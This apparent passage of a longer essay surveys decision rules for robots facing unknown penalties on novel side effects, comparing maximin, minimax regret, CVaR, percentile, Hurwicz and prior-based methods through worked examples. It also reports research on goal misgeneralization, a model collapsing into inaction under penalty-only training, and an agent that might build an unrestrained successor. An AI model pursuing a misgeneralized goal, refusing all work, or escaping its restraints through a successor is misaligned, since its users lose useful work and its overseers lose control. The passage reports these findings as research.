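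Another approach is to draw a finite sample of complete models and look for a policy with low regret on all of them. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2017) do this in *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)*, where both the transition probabilities and the rewards are unknown. They also tried two simpler goals in place of regret. One adds up how far each action's immediate reward falls short of the best immediate reward in that state. The other seeks a policy whose regret would not fall if the robot changed its behavior at any single time step. On an inventory problem and a disaster-rescue problem, these simpler goals led to lower regret than approximating minimax regret directly. But a limit on regret over a sample is guaranteed only for the models in that sample, so the robot will not plan for a heavy penalty on the new effect if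 none of them contains one.

### One penalty at every step

Planners often save time by working backward from the last step and solving each step separately. Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, use maximin this way to choose a sequence of medical treatments. At each stage, their method selects the treatment with the best worst-case average outcome, given the worst cases computed for later stages. This works because the unknown probabilities at one stage do not restrict those at another.

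An unknown penalty weight is different because it must stay the same throughout the run. Suppose the robot reaches the unfamiliar surface twice, with no detour, and plans to cross the first time and stay put the second. If w is 0, it loses 10 by not crossing again. If w is 15, it loses 5 by having crossed once. The largest regret is therefore 10. An adversary who could choose w separately at each step would pick 15 for the first encounter and 0 for the second. The regret would then be 15, which no single penalty could produce. Regan and Boutilier avoid step-by-step planning for this reason.

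*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) offers a partial way around this difficulty. It shows that a policy's regret is the average total of the gaps from its actions. An action's gap is how much worse it is to take that action and then act optimally than to act optimally from the current state. A planner can add up these gaps step by step. When the unknowns at different steps are linked, the planner can restrict the adversary to changing them at most once every n steps. A larger n gives a more accurate regret but takes more computation.

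Rigter and colleagues presented their method as exact when the unknowns at different states and actions are independent. But *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimizing the largest regret is NP-hard even with this kind of independence, which makes it doubtful that an efficient exact method exists. The likely reason is that each gap depends on the best value the robot could still achieve, which depends on unknowns elsewhere in the problem.

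Maximin can also be hard to compute. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), even finding the worst case of a given policy can be NP-hard when a shared factor links the unknown transition probabilities of different states. But for unknown penalties in a known environment, maximin clearly takes less computation than minimax regret.

### Finding out which rewards matter

Regan and Boutilier think the extra computation is worthwhile because regret indicates what the robot needs to learn. In their experiments, a simulated user answered questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?" Each time, b was the midpoint of the reward's current range, so each answer halved that range.

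They compared two ways of choosing the next question. The simpler one asks about the reward with the widest range of possible values. The other also considers how often the robot's current plan, or the adversary's rival plan, would collect that reward, because a wide range does not matter if neither plan would collect it.

In the shortcut example with the detour, the robot would ask whether w is at least 7.5. If the answer is yes, w is between 7.5 and 15, so crossing is worth at most 2.5. The detour is then the best plan, and the largest regret is 0. If the answer is no, the robot can cross with a largest regret of 1.5. Either answer removes most of the potential regret without determining the exact value of w.

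The first experiment used 20 random problems, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With minimax regret and the more selective way of choosing questions, the robot had a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. Its policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50, but it needed more answers to prove this.

With the selective method, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width at the end. The robot asked nothing about most of the rewards and up to eight questions about a few important ones. When it used minimax regret but always asked about the widest range, it cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. Most of what the robot did not know about the rewards did not affect what it should do.

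The second experiment divided computing resources between two servers as demand changed. Each server had three possible levels of demand, and there were three units of resource to divide, which gave 90 states, 10 actions and 900 combinations of state and action. Questions were slow to answer, because a server had to run a simulation to calculate the value of receiving a given amount of resource. Regan and Boutilier used the faster approximation and brought the largest regret almost to zero in 200 questions. The robot asked about 12% of the combinations, whereas a robot that planned by maximin and chose its questions from the maximin policy asked about just over 68%.

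In the random problems, the robot that used regret soon had a better guaranteed minimum than the robots that used maximin, even though maximin aims directly at that minimum. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to better questions. The robot learned more about the rewards that mattered, which raised the worst case of its plan. The result supports using regret to choose questions, but is weaker evidence that a robot should act on minimax regret when it cannot ask any. A designer could use regret to choose the questions and maximin to choose the final plan.

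The method suits novel features in one respect, because the robot can ask about states it has never visited. But the method needs upper and lower limits for every reward before the first question, and the range of a penalty with no upper limit has no midpoint.

### Measuring what the training data leave out

Lazzati and Metelli arrive at minimax regret from a more general problem. They suppose a designer has some feedback about the true reward function and wants to use it for a particular purpose. Each purpose has its own measure of loss. For imitating an expert, the loss is the difference in value between the expert's policy and the robot's. For planning, it is the difference in value between the best policy and the robot's, which is regret. They recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over all the reward functions that fit the feedback, so for planning they recommend minimax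 regret.

They call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for that purpose. If it is too large, the designer must gather more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. In the shortcut example with the detour, the uninformativeness is 6 for a robot that must choose a single plan. More demonstrations on familiar ground will not reduce it, because they give no information about w.

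The same feedback can be adequate for imitation. A robot that copies the expert exactly, in the place where the expert worked, has no loss under any reward function. The unknown penalty becomes a problem only when the robot tries to do better than the expert or has to work somewhere new.

Measuring the loss also avoids the unnecessarily strict standard of Skalse and colleagues, who had asked whether the same behavior is best under every reward function that fits the feedback. Lazzati and Metelli describe a case with two possible reward functions. Under one, action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0. Under the other, A is worth slightly less than 1, say 0.95, and B is worth 1. The best action differs between the two, but a robot that chooses A loses at most 0.05.

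Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm estimates how much better one given policy is than another, but it does not choose a policy. It runs in a reasonable time because this comparison is much simpler than planning.

### Training on the situations with the most regret

The methods so far calculate a plan from an explicit model. Many robots instead learn by trial and error, usually by maximizing their average reward over a range of training situations. Such a robot may learn the wrong goal if the situations that would reveal the mistake are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. If the cheese is almost always in the top left corner, the mouse may learn to go to that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because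 the mouse still moves through new mazes skillfully but pursues the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training on average reward permits this failure. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and training stops once the policy is within 0.02 of the best average score. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can stop with this policy. If the cheese is away from the corner in nearly every maze after training, the same mouse will do very badly.

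They then consider training by minimax regret, in which an adversary selects the mazes where the mouse's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, is largest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will choose mazes with the cheese somewhere else. They prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible largest regret is also within ε of the best average score on any mix of mazes from the same collection. Because the mouse can see the maze, some policy does the best thing in every maze, so the smallest possible largest regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore on average.

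Maximin does not offer the same protection. Every policy scores 0 in an unsolvable maze, so if there is one, the worst case is 0 whether or not the mouse looks for the cheese. An adversary that minimizes the mouse's score can keep selecting that maze, and the mouse then learns nothing. Regret in an unsolvable maze is 0, so an adversary that maximizes regret will select other mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirm that maximin training can lead to goal misgeneralization when the best achievable score in some situations is low.

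The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training mazes in that world usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible, while the telling mazes had 10 keys and only 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of telling mazes in training from none to all, then scored the trained mice on telling mazes alone.

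With ordinary training on random mazes, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless mazes that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one made up about 10% of the supply in the corner and key worlds, or about 1% in the dish world. Regret-based training did better in most cases. In the corner world, 1% was enough for every regret-based method, and some needed less. The most capable version could also edit mazes to make similar ones, and it calculated the best possible score in each maze exactly. It performed well in all three worlds at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to 1 maze in 100,000.

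A designer usually has to estimate the best possible score, and an error in that estimate can undo the advantage of using regret. The more practical versions used the highest score that the mouse had achieved in a maze. This worked poorly in the key world, where the same editing method did worse than ordinary training. The informative mazes had so few chests that high scores were hard to achieve by chance. The mouse's highest score therefore underestimated the best possible score, which made the estimated regret too low, and the adversary neglected the mazes that the mouse most needed.

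A more serious obstacle to using this method for unknown penalties is that Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable in the rare situations, so the mouse gets the correct score even after the adversary has moved the cheese. They acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these situations. A simulator can add lava to the map for a robot that has never encountered it, but someone still has to set the penalty for crossing it. If the designer forgot to include a penalty, the robot gets full reward for crossing, the measured regret is 0, and the robot learns default-allow.

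The adversary could choose the penalty as well as the map, as in Regan and Boutilier's game. But even a robot that can see the map cannot see the penalty, so no policy is best in every case, and the minimax regret is usually above 0. The theorem then gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on the largest penalty the designer lets the adversary choose.

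## The case for using probabilities instead of either worst case

Neither maximin nor minimax regret takes account of how likely each penalty is. Critics of both rules think the robot should assign a probability to each possible penalty, even for an effect it has never encountered. They disagree about how it should use those probabilities.

### Planning with the expected penalty

The simplest method is to multiply each possible penalty by its probability, add the results and treat the total as the true penalty. If every w from 0 to 15 is equally likely, the expected penalty is 7.5, so crossing is worth 2.5 on average and the robot crosses. The planner needs no imagined adversary and solves only one ordinary planning problem, however many novel features there are.

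When there are only two plans, minimax regret makes the same choice as using a particular average. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows the value of the status quo but has only upper and lower limits for the value of a new policy. Under minimax regret, the planner chooses as if they expected the new policy's value to be the midpoint of its limits. Similarly, if the penalty is between 0 and 15, a robot that crosses under minimax regret acts as if it expected a penalty of 7.5. The maximin planner in the same paper keeps the status quo whatever the voting data show, because the data never raise the new policy's lower limit above the value of the status quo.

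Nate Soares defends expected utility in *Knightian uncertainty a rejection of the MMEU rule*. Under the MMEU rule (maximize minimum expected utility), an agent averages over the uncertainty for which it has probabilities and assumes the worst about the rest. The maximin robot follows this rule, because V is already an average over chance events such as a wheel slipping, and the robot assumes the worst only about w.

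Soares argues that such an agent is not even cautious, because it guards against only one kind of uncertainty. In one example, the agent must open drawer A or drawer B of a box without knowing which of two boxes it faces. Drawer B pays $2 or $10, depending on the box. In the worse box, drawer A has a higher average payoff than drawer B but a 99% chance of losing $1,000. The agent assumes that it faces the worse box and compares only the average payoffs there, so it opens drawer A.

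In another example, a tennis match is over, and the agent thinks the probability that a given player won is either 0 or 1, but doesn't know which. It would refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one in its favor.

Soares argues that caution belongs in the utilities. Soares would give up a dollar of expected winnings to avoid a chance of losing $898, because the loss would hurt more than the extra winnings would help. Once the utilities include that hurt, a special rule for bad outcomes counts it twice. Similarly, if a ruined floor would be terrible, w should already be large. This is good advice when someone can say how bad the damage would be, but the robot does not know this for a novel feature.

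### Averaging over the worst share of cases

An expected penalty does not reflect how widely the possibilities are spread. A surface that is equally likely to carry a penalty of 1,000 or a benefit of 985 also has an expected penalty of 7.5, so the robot would cross it as readily as one with a known penalty of 7.5.

How much the spread of possible results should matter depends on the robot's job. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, compare a self-driving car that detects a strange object in the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a strange floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, but a mistake by the vacuum cleaner would do much less harm. To handle both situations, they use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over a chosen fraction of cases, counted from the worst.

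In the shortcut example, the worst fifth of cases have penalties from 12 to 15. These penalties average 13.5, so crossing has a CVaR of 10 − 13.5 = −3.5. Staying is worth 0 in every case, so the robot stays.

More generally, if the robot averages over the worst share s of cases, the penalties run from 15 − 15s to 15, and their average is 15 − 7.5s. The robot crosses when s is more than two thirds, because the average is then below 10. When s is 1, the robot uses the expected penalty, and as s shrinks toward 0, the method approaches maximin.

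CVaR is also convenient to compute. Brown and colleagues use a standard formula for it:

CVaR = maximum over σ of (σ − (average shortfall below σ) / s)

The best σ is the value at the edge of the worst share, which is −2 for crossing when s is one fifth. In the worst fifth of cases, the value of crossing is below −2 by 1.5 on average, so the average shortfall over all cases is 0.3. Dividing that by 0.2 gives 1.5, and subtracting 1.5 from −2 gives −3.5, as before. With a sample of possible rewards, a planner can use this formula to find the best policy with a linear program. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

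They worry that attention to the worst cases alone can produce silly behavior, such as a car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their full method, BROIL, therefore chooses the policy that maximizes a mixture:

λ × (average value) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

When s is one fifth, this is 2.5λ − 3.5(1 − λ) for crossing, so the robot crosses if λ is above 7/12, or about 0.58.

In one experiment, a factory could replace parts in an aging machine or do nothing. Doing nothing was cheap on average but had a small chance of being very expensive, and the risk grew as the machine aged. The experimenters drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and computed the CVaR from the worst 1% of cases. The factory never replaced anything when all the weight was on the average. When all the weight was on the CVaR, it always replaced parts in the oldest of the machine's four stages and sometimes in the two stages before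 it. Intermediate weights greatly improved the worst cases for a small loss on average.

A second experiment used a grid of red and white cells. One demonstration suggested that white was better than red, but it covered only part of the grid and did not show how bad red was. Measured against the demonstrator, BROIL's policies had a better average and CVaR than policies from a maximin method or a method that ignored risk. However, Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the same inferred distribution of rewards that BROIL had used for planning. The comparison therefore shows that BROIL makes good use of a distribution, but it did not test whether that distribution was right.

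*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions, such as a robot's positions and movements.

Someone still has to choose s and λ. In *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor weight the worst case against the value under a best guess at the rewards, and show how to compute the best policies for every possible weighting. The designer can then compare these policies and decide how much performance to give up for a better worst case. If the best guess for w is 7.5, crossing has a value of 2.5 under that guess and −5 in the worst case, so the robot crosses when the guess gets more than two thirds of the weight.

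*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) describes an agent whose caution depends on its uncertainty about how its environment works. An imagined adversary may alter the agent's predictions, with more freedom when the agent's beliefs are spread over many possibilities and less as the agent learns. If the only outcomes are one good and one catastrophic, the agent acts as though it used CVaR. For example, if the catastrophe has a probability of 10% and the adversary can raise it to 20%, the agent acts as though it averaged over the worst half of cases.

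In the worked example, an agent crawls over a bridge until it is about 98.3% sure that the bridge is safe, then sprints. The adversary doesn't affect this decision, because it lowers the values of crawling and sprinting equally around the switching point. An agent that maximized expected value would switch at the same confidence. A novel penalty creates a further difficulty, because the agent's caution about it would never decline on familiar terrain.

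### Percentile criteria

A robot can limit how often it will do worse than some value, instead of averaging the worst cases. A percentile criterion picks the plan with the highest value that the robot will reach with a given probability, such as 80%. In finance, this value is called value at risk. In the shortcut example, there is an 80% chance that w is at most 12, and so that crossing is worth at least −2. Staying is certain to be worth 0, so the robot stays. If it requires a confidence of c, the relevant penalty is 15c, and it crosses only when c is below two thirds.

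A percentile does not depend on how bad the excluded cases are. Suppose a surface has a 96% chance of being harmless and otherwise carries a penalty of 1,000. A robot that requires 95% confidence crosses, since it is at least 95% sure of gaining the full 10. It would also cross if the penalty were a million. The expected penalty is 40, so a robot that averages over all cases does not cross. Neither does one that averages over the worst 5% of cases, where the average penalty is 800. Brown and colleagues reject the percentile criterion partly for this reason.

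It is also hard to compute. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports a proof by Delage and Mannor that the problem is NP-hard for general distributions over the rewards. Efficient methods exist if the prior over the rewards is Gaussian (bell-shaped), because the value of any plan is then Gaussian too, and its percentile depends only on its average and standard deviation. A Gaussian with the same average and standard deviation as the uniform prior puts the 80th percentile of w at about 11.1 instead of 12, and the robot still stays.

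### Hurwicz's mix of the best and worst cases

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise for people who have too little evidence to assign probabilities. It scores each plan by a weighted average of its two extremes:

score = q × (worst value) + (1 − q) × (best value)

If q is the weight on the worst case, crossing has a score of −5q + 10(1 − q), or 10 − 15q, and the robot crosses if q is below two thirds. With q = 1 the rule is maximin. The weight describes the decision maker's pessimism, not the probability of the worst case, and it is the same for every decision.

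| Rule | Score for crossing | Choice | The robot crosses when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty | 2.5 | Cross | the expected penalty is below 10 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | −3.5 | Stay | the averaged share is above 2/3 |
| Equal mix of average and CVaR | −0.5 | Stay | the weight on the average is above 7/12 |
| Percentile, 80% confidence | −2 | Stay | the required confidence is below 2/3 |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 2.5 | Cross | the weight on the worst case is below 2/3 |

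Hurwicz was looking for principles that would force a decision maker to consider only the extremes. Richard Pettigrew gives a simplified version of the result in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). Apart from consistent preferences, the result needs three assumptions. A plan that is at least as good as another in every case is at least as good overall. Rearranging a plan's values among the cases does not change how good the plan is. If each of two plans has the same value in both of two cases, merging those cases does not change which plan is better.

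Suppose the robot lists three kinds of surface, and we write each plan as its values on them. The plans (−5, −5, 10) and (10, −5, −5) are equally good because they differ only in how the surfaces are labeled. The plans (10, −5, −5) and (−5, 10, 10) are also equally good. Each plan has the same value on the last two surfaces, so the robot may merge those surfaces, which leaves (10, −5) and (−5, 10), and these again differ only in their labels. So (−5, −5, 10) is as good as (−5, 10, 10). Any plan (−5, x, 10) with x between −5 and 10 is at least as good as the first of these and no better than the second, so x makes no difference.

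This is hard to accept, because (−5, 10, 10) is never worse than (−5, −5, 10) and is better in one case. Pettigrew points out that the assumptions contradict each other if such a plan must count as strictly better. He is sympathetic to Hurwicz's approach but finds it too restrictive to look only at the extremes. A reader of the post suggested that the result should be expected, since anyone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the cases in between.

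### A prior that makes novelty unattractive

The designer can also build caution into the prior and let the agent maximize its expected reward as usual. An earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), describes an agent that still relies on a worst case. The agent collects its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%, then plans for the worst of them. At times it lets a mentor, such as a human operator, choose the action instead.

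Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, replace the worst case with a single large negative number. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little from trying anything new and could lose a lot. Suppose it expects an average reward of 0.9 if it continues as before, and a new scheme could raise this to 1 at most. If L is 99, any probability above 0.1% that the scheme leads to −99 forever makes it worse than continuing as before.

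The agent has to keep taking that possibility seriously even though it has never received a negative reward, so Ebtekar and Cohen use a prior over every environment that a computer program can generate. Each additional bit in a program's length halves its prior probability. If a program fits the agent's history, so does a longer version that adds a short test for some event that has never happened and gives a reward of −L forever once it does. Past observations can't favor the original over the longer version, just as training on dirt and grass gives no information about lava. The longer version's probability relative to the original therefore depends on the length of the test, so the agent gives the most probability to penalties triggered by simple new events.

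The agent hands control to a mentor when the predicted value of its best plan falls to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, the predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so the mentor takes over by the time p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 99, that probability is 2%.

The agent also hands control to the mentors at random so that it can learn from them. The probability that it starts a period of mentor control is about 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000, though these periods gradually become longer.

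In their capability theorem, one of two main results, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. When the number of steps grows a thousandfold, the bound on the number of exceptions grows only about a hundredfold. The agent also spends a shrinking share of its time under a mentor's control. The theorem assumes that the prior includes the true environment and that the true rewards never fall below 0.

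According to the safety theorem, the agent does not act on its own in situations that are too novel, and does not choose actions that would create them. The measure of novelty is based on how easily a short program could pick out a moment from everything before it. If L is large enough, the agent will never cause a given simple event before a mentor does. This is an advantage for side effects because it holds even if the designers have not thought of the event or given it a penalty.

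A larger L covers more complicated events. Each additional bit in the shortest program that recognizes the event doubles the L required, so an event that takes 20 more bits to describe needs an L about a million times larger. A larger L also makes the agent more cautious, because a mentor must have caused the event more times before the agent is guaranteed to be allowed to cause it. The bound on the expected number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L, and the bound on how far the agent falls short of its mentors also grows.

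The method has serious limitations, which Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge. No computer can calculate the prior exactly. The agent also avoids good new events along with bad ones, so it may be unable to do anything that requires more skill than its mentors have. The mentors must be safe, and the agent might build a successor that lacks these restraints. No experiment has yet tested whether any L gives an acceptable balance between safety and performance.

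When penalties are unknown, L works much like the upper limit on w, except that the robot multiplies L by a probability. Unlike a maximin robot, this robot refuses to cross only if the heavy penalty is likely enough, and the larger L is, the less likely the penalty has to be.

### Where the prior comes from

The main objection to all these methods except Hurwicz's is that a prior over a weight nobody has observed is arbitrary. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) grants that decisions based on a prior may be compelling if the prior is credible, but says that Bayesians have long struggled to explain which priors are credible. The choice of prior usually matters less as data accumulate, because people with different priors come to agree. But unless the prior links a novel weight to familiar ones, training data do not affect the novel weight's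 probabilities, and the designer's assumption determines what the robot does.

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness et al., 2021) trained a simulated robot on demonstrations that included asphalt and grass but no mud. A standard learning method left mud at its starting weight of 0, above grass at −0.30, so the robot drove through it. The paper's Bayesian method uses the average of the possible weights unless uncertainty about a terrain exceeds a threshold, in which case it uses the lowest. Uncertainty stayed below the threshold in these tests, so the robot used averages rather than the worst case.

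| Method | Weight on mud | Time in mud, scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | 0 | 31% | 17% | 90% |
| Bayesian, nearly uniform prior | −0.69 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Bayesian, informed prior | −1.25 | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Both priors kept the robot out of mud far better than default-allow did, although in the second scenario the detour made its route more than 60% longer. The demonstrations were the same in every row, so in the first scenario the designer's choice of prior alone cut the time in mud from 21% to 6%.

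A uniform prior does not avoid this choice, because the result depends on how the designer lists the possibilities. If a surface is either harmless or carries a penalty of 15, equal probabilities give an expected penalty of 7.5, and the robot crosses. If the designer instead lists harmless, scratched, stained and dented, with a penalty of 15 for each kind of damage, the expected penalty is 11.25 and the robot stays, even though the designer has learned nothing new about the surface. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, note that equal probabilities are the only way to express complete ignorance within the theory of subjective probability. They avoid the dependence on the list by not assuming a fixed one, but the resulting rule considers only the best and worst outcomes.

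Defenders of probabilities reply that bounds are arbitrary too. Xu and Mannor observe that the quality of a worst-case solution depends heavily on the uncertainty set, which planners often choose by an ad hoc criterion. If there is no detour, a maximin robot crosses when the designer sets the upper limit on w at 9.9 and stays when the limit is 10.1. If the robot instead uses a uniform prior from 0 to the limit, the expected penalty barely changes between the two cases, and the robot crosses in both.

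The reply shows that opponents of priors have the same problem, but it doesn't solve the problem. A decision based on a prior can be just as sensitive to the prior's tail, the range of rare and severe penalties. If the designer adds a 0.1% chance of a penalty of 1,000 to the uniform prior, the expected penalty rises only to about 8.5, and the robot still crosses. With a 1% chance, it rises to about 17.4, and the robot stays. It is hard to see how anyone could tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance for a surface that nobody has tested.

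A prior can also leave out a severe penalty, and then no observation can raise that penalty's probability above 0. Ganguly and Křetínský give an example in which an agent's model assigns no probability to a catastrophe and predicts a value of 57.5. An adversary that can only reweight the outcomes the model allows lowers this to −3.4, while one that can shift probability to outcomes outside the model lowers it to −345. An imagined adversary therefore protects against an omission in the prior only if it can shift probability to the missing outcome.

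Unlike bounds, priors have the advantage that they can use experience with other novel features. Brown and colleagues suggest taking a prior from historical data or from similar tasks. If earlier robots crossed 200 unfamiliar floors without damage, there is good reason to doubt that the next floor is likely to be fragile. The same record is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. If 1% of such floors carried a penalty of 1,000, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing none among 200, yet the expected penalty of 10 would cancel the gain of 10 from crossing.

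A designer who cannot settle on one prior can use several. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes rules that apply maximin or minimax regret to the average results under a set of priors. Both rules maximize the expected value if the set contains only one prior, and they become ordinary maximin and minimax regret if it contains every possible prior.

Suppose w is either 0 or 15, and the designer is confident only that the probability of 15 is between 30% and 60%. Crossing is worth at least 1 on average under every such prior, so the robot crosses under both rules. If the range extends to 80%, crossing could be worth −2 on average, so a robot using maximin stays put. A robot using minimax regret still crosses, because the largest average regret is 4 for crossing and 7 for staying. Rough probabilities can therefore lead both rules to the same choice, provided the designer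 has good reason to believe that the probability of the heavy penalty is below two thirds.

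## Why maximin refuses to act, and when it does not

A robot that uses maximin ignores how likely each penalty is, so it decides whether to act by comparing only the plan's gain with the heaviest possible penalty.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose a plan earns a task reward of R and changes one novel feature by an average amount c, and the penalty weight could be anything from a to b. The plan is worth R − wc. Its value is lowest at w = b, so the worst case is R − bc. The null policy is worth 0 under every weight. If the robot has no other options, it acts only when

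R > b × c

In the shortcut example, R is 10 and c is 1, so the robot crosses if b is below 10 and stays if b is above 10. The lower limit a makes no difference. Even if crossing might bring a benefit of 1,000 (a = −1,000), the robot stays whenever b is above 10.

Because c is an average, even a small risk of a novel effect counts. If a route worth 10 has a 1-in-1,000 chance of damaging an unfamiliar object, c is 0.001, and the robot takes the route as long as b is below 10,000. But whenever c is above 0, some value of b is large enough to keep the robot at home. As b grows without limit, maximin becomes default-deny, rejecting every plan with any chance of a novel effect and picking the best of the rest. Liu and colleagues' adversary has the same effect because it can make rewards arbitrarily bad in situations the reference policy never reaches.

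In a busy hospital, almost any trip down a corridor could disturb something the robot's training didn't cover. If every useful plan carries such a risk, only the null policy remains.

Designers sometimes want a robot not to act. In one version of their planner, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure rewards against the starting state, so the robot tries to stay in place when its reward estimates vary widely, which they describe as desirable.

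### Agents trained on penalties alone

The condition R > bc also fails when there is no gain to weigh against the penalty, and then even a small, known penalty is enough to stop an agent. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) found this when they trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They compared five training signals, one of which was only a penalty for faulty steps. With that signal, the model's success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. A model that attempts nothing makes no faulty steps, and Li and Shi call this the inaction trap.

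The three signals that contained no penalty kept the model proving theorems in every run. The fifth signal combined the penalty with credit for good steps. Two of its runs collapsed, and the third reached a 100% success rate. Because results varied so much between runs, Li and Shi draw conclusions only about which signals avoided collapse, not about exact success rates.

Adding a reward for success does not always remove the danger of inaction. The usual training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the average. On a hard task, every attempt may fail. All of them then receive the same reward, R, so only the penalties, c, determine their ranking, and an attempt that does nothing scores best.

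Li and Shi recommend keeping the reward for success as the main signal and penalizing specific bad actions, not a lack of progress. They also give credit for the permitted alternative and show the model a few examples of it. They tested penalties for destructive commands on a smaller model that worked with real computer files. With both the penalties and the reward for success, the model committed 0.66 violations per task, compared with 3.71 with the reward alone. It also took about three times as many productive actions. But both versions solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so the test does not show how much the penalties would reduce a more capable model's success.

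The designers of these penalties knew what they were penalizing, so the experiments did not involve maximin. A maximin robot does have a gain to pursue. But as b increases, the gain affects the robot's ranking of plans less and less, and eventually it behaves as if it had been trained on penalties alone.

### Several novel features at once

If a plan changes several novel features and each weight has its own range, every weight is at its upper limit in the worst case:

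worst case = R − b₁c₁ − b₂c₂ − … − bₙcₙ

Suppose a route is worth 15 and has ten novel effects of one unit each, with unknown penalties between 0 and 2. No single effect could cancel the gain, but the worst case is 15 − 20 = −5, so the robot stays. If the penalties were independent and every value from 0 to 2 were equally likely, the route would be worth 5 on average, and the robot would lose by taking it only about one time in 400.

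A robot that distinguishes more kinds of side effect may therefore be less willing to act. One robot might treat all damage to a floor as a single feature with a penalty of up to 15. Another might list scratches, stains and dents separately, each with a penalty of up to 15. If crossing the floor could cause all three, the worst-case penalty for damage is 15 for the first robot and 45 for the second.

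### One worst case per run or one per step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot, which plans for the worst weights in a sample, can do so in two ways:

- whole path: choose the path that maximizes the minimum over w of (the total reward along the path under w)
- each step: choose the path that maximizes the total of (the minimum over w of the reward at that step)

Suppose a route worth 12 crosses moss and then gravel, and the robot has drawn two sets of weights. In one set, the penalty is 8 for moss and 1 for gravel. The other set swaps these penalties. The total penalty is 9 under either set, so a robot that uses one set for the whole route has a worst case of 3 and takes the route. A robot that picks the worst set at each step counts 8 for both moss and gravel. Its worst case is −4, so it stays, although neither set makes the route worse than doing nothing.

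The step-by-step method is always at least as cautious, because the sum of the worst results at each step can never exceed the worst total. When only one feature is novel and every other weight is known, the two methods agree, since b is the worst weight at every step.

Nevertheless, the step-by-step method was much more robust in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' preliminary tests, and the choice between it and the whole-path method affected the results more than any other choice they compared. They suspect that sampling explains the difference, because the whole-path method needs a single draw to contain the worst case for every type of terrain, while the step-by-step method can take the worst case for each terrain from a different draw.

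For example, suppose there are three new terrains, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting a heavy penalty in any given draw. After 50 draws, there is about a 98% chance that all three terrains have had a heavy penalty at least once, but only about a 5% chance that all three had one in the same draw. A robot that uses the whole-path method will therefore usually underestimate how bad a path across all three could be.

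If this explanation is right, the extra caution made up for a sample that was too small. A robot with an exact uncertainty set would not need the extra caution, which would only make it more reluctant to act. The step-by-step method does have a practical advantage, because it gives every state a fixed reward and so works with an ordinary planner, while the whole-path method requires a linear program.

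### When a maximin robot acts

The simplest exception is a useful plan with no novel effects, such as the detour. Maximin also acts when the penalty has a known upper limit below the gain. If someone who knows the surface can say that w is at most 8, crossing is worth at least 2, and the robot crosses. Any limit below 10 leads to the same choice, so the limit does not have to be precise.

A robot may also act because doing nothing has a known penalty. Suppose it is carrying medicine, and staying put has a penalty of 20. Crossing has a worst case of 10 − b, so the robot crosses if b is below 30. This penalty raises the threshold from 10 to 30, but with no limit on b the robot would still stay.

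The threshold disappears if doing nothing causes more of the same novel effect than acting does. Suppose a leaking pipe will damage three units of an unfamiliar floor unless the robot closes a valve, and crossing the floor to reach the valve damages one unit. The worst case is −3b for staying and 10 − b for crossing, so the robot crosses however large b is. When b is very large, a maximin robot picks the plan with the least novel change, which is not always the null policy.

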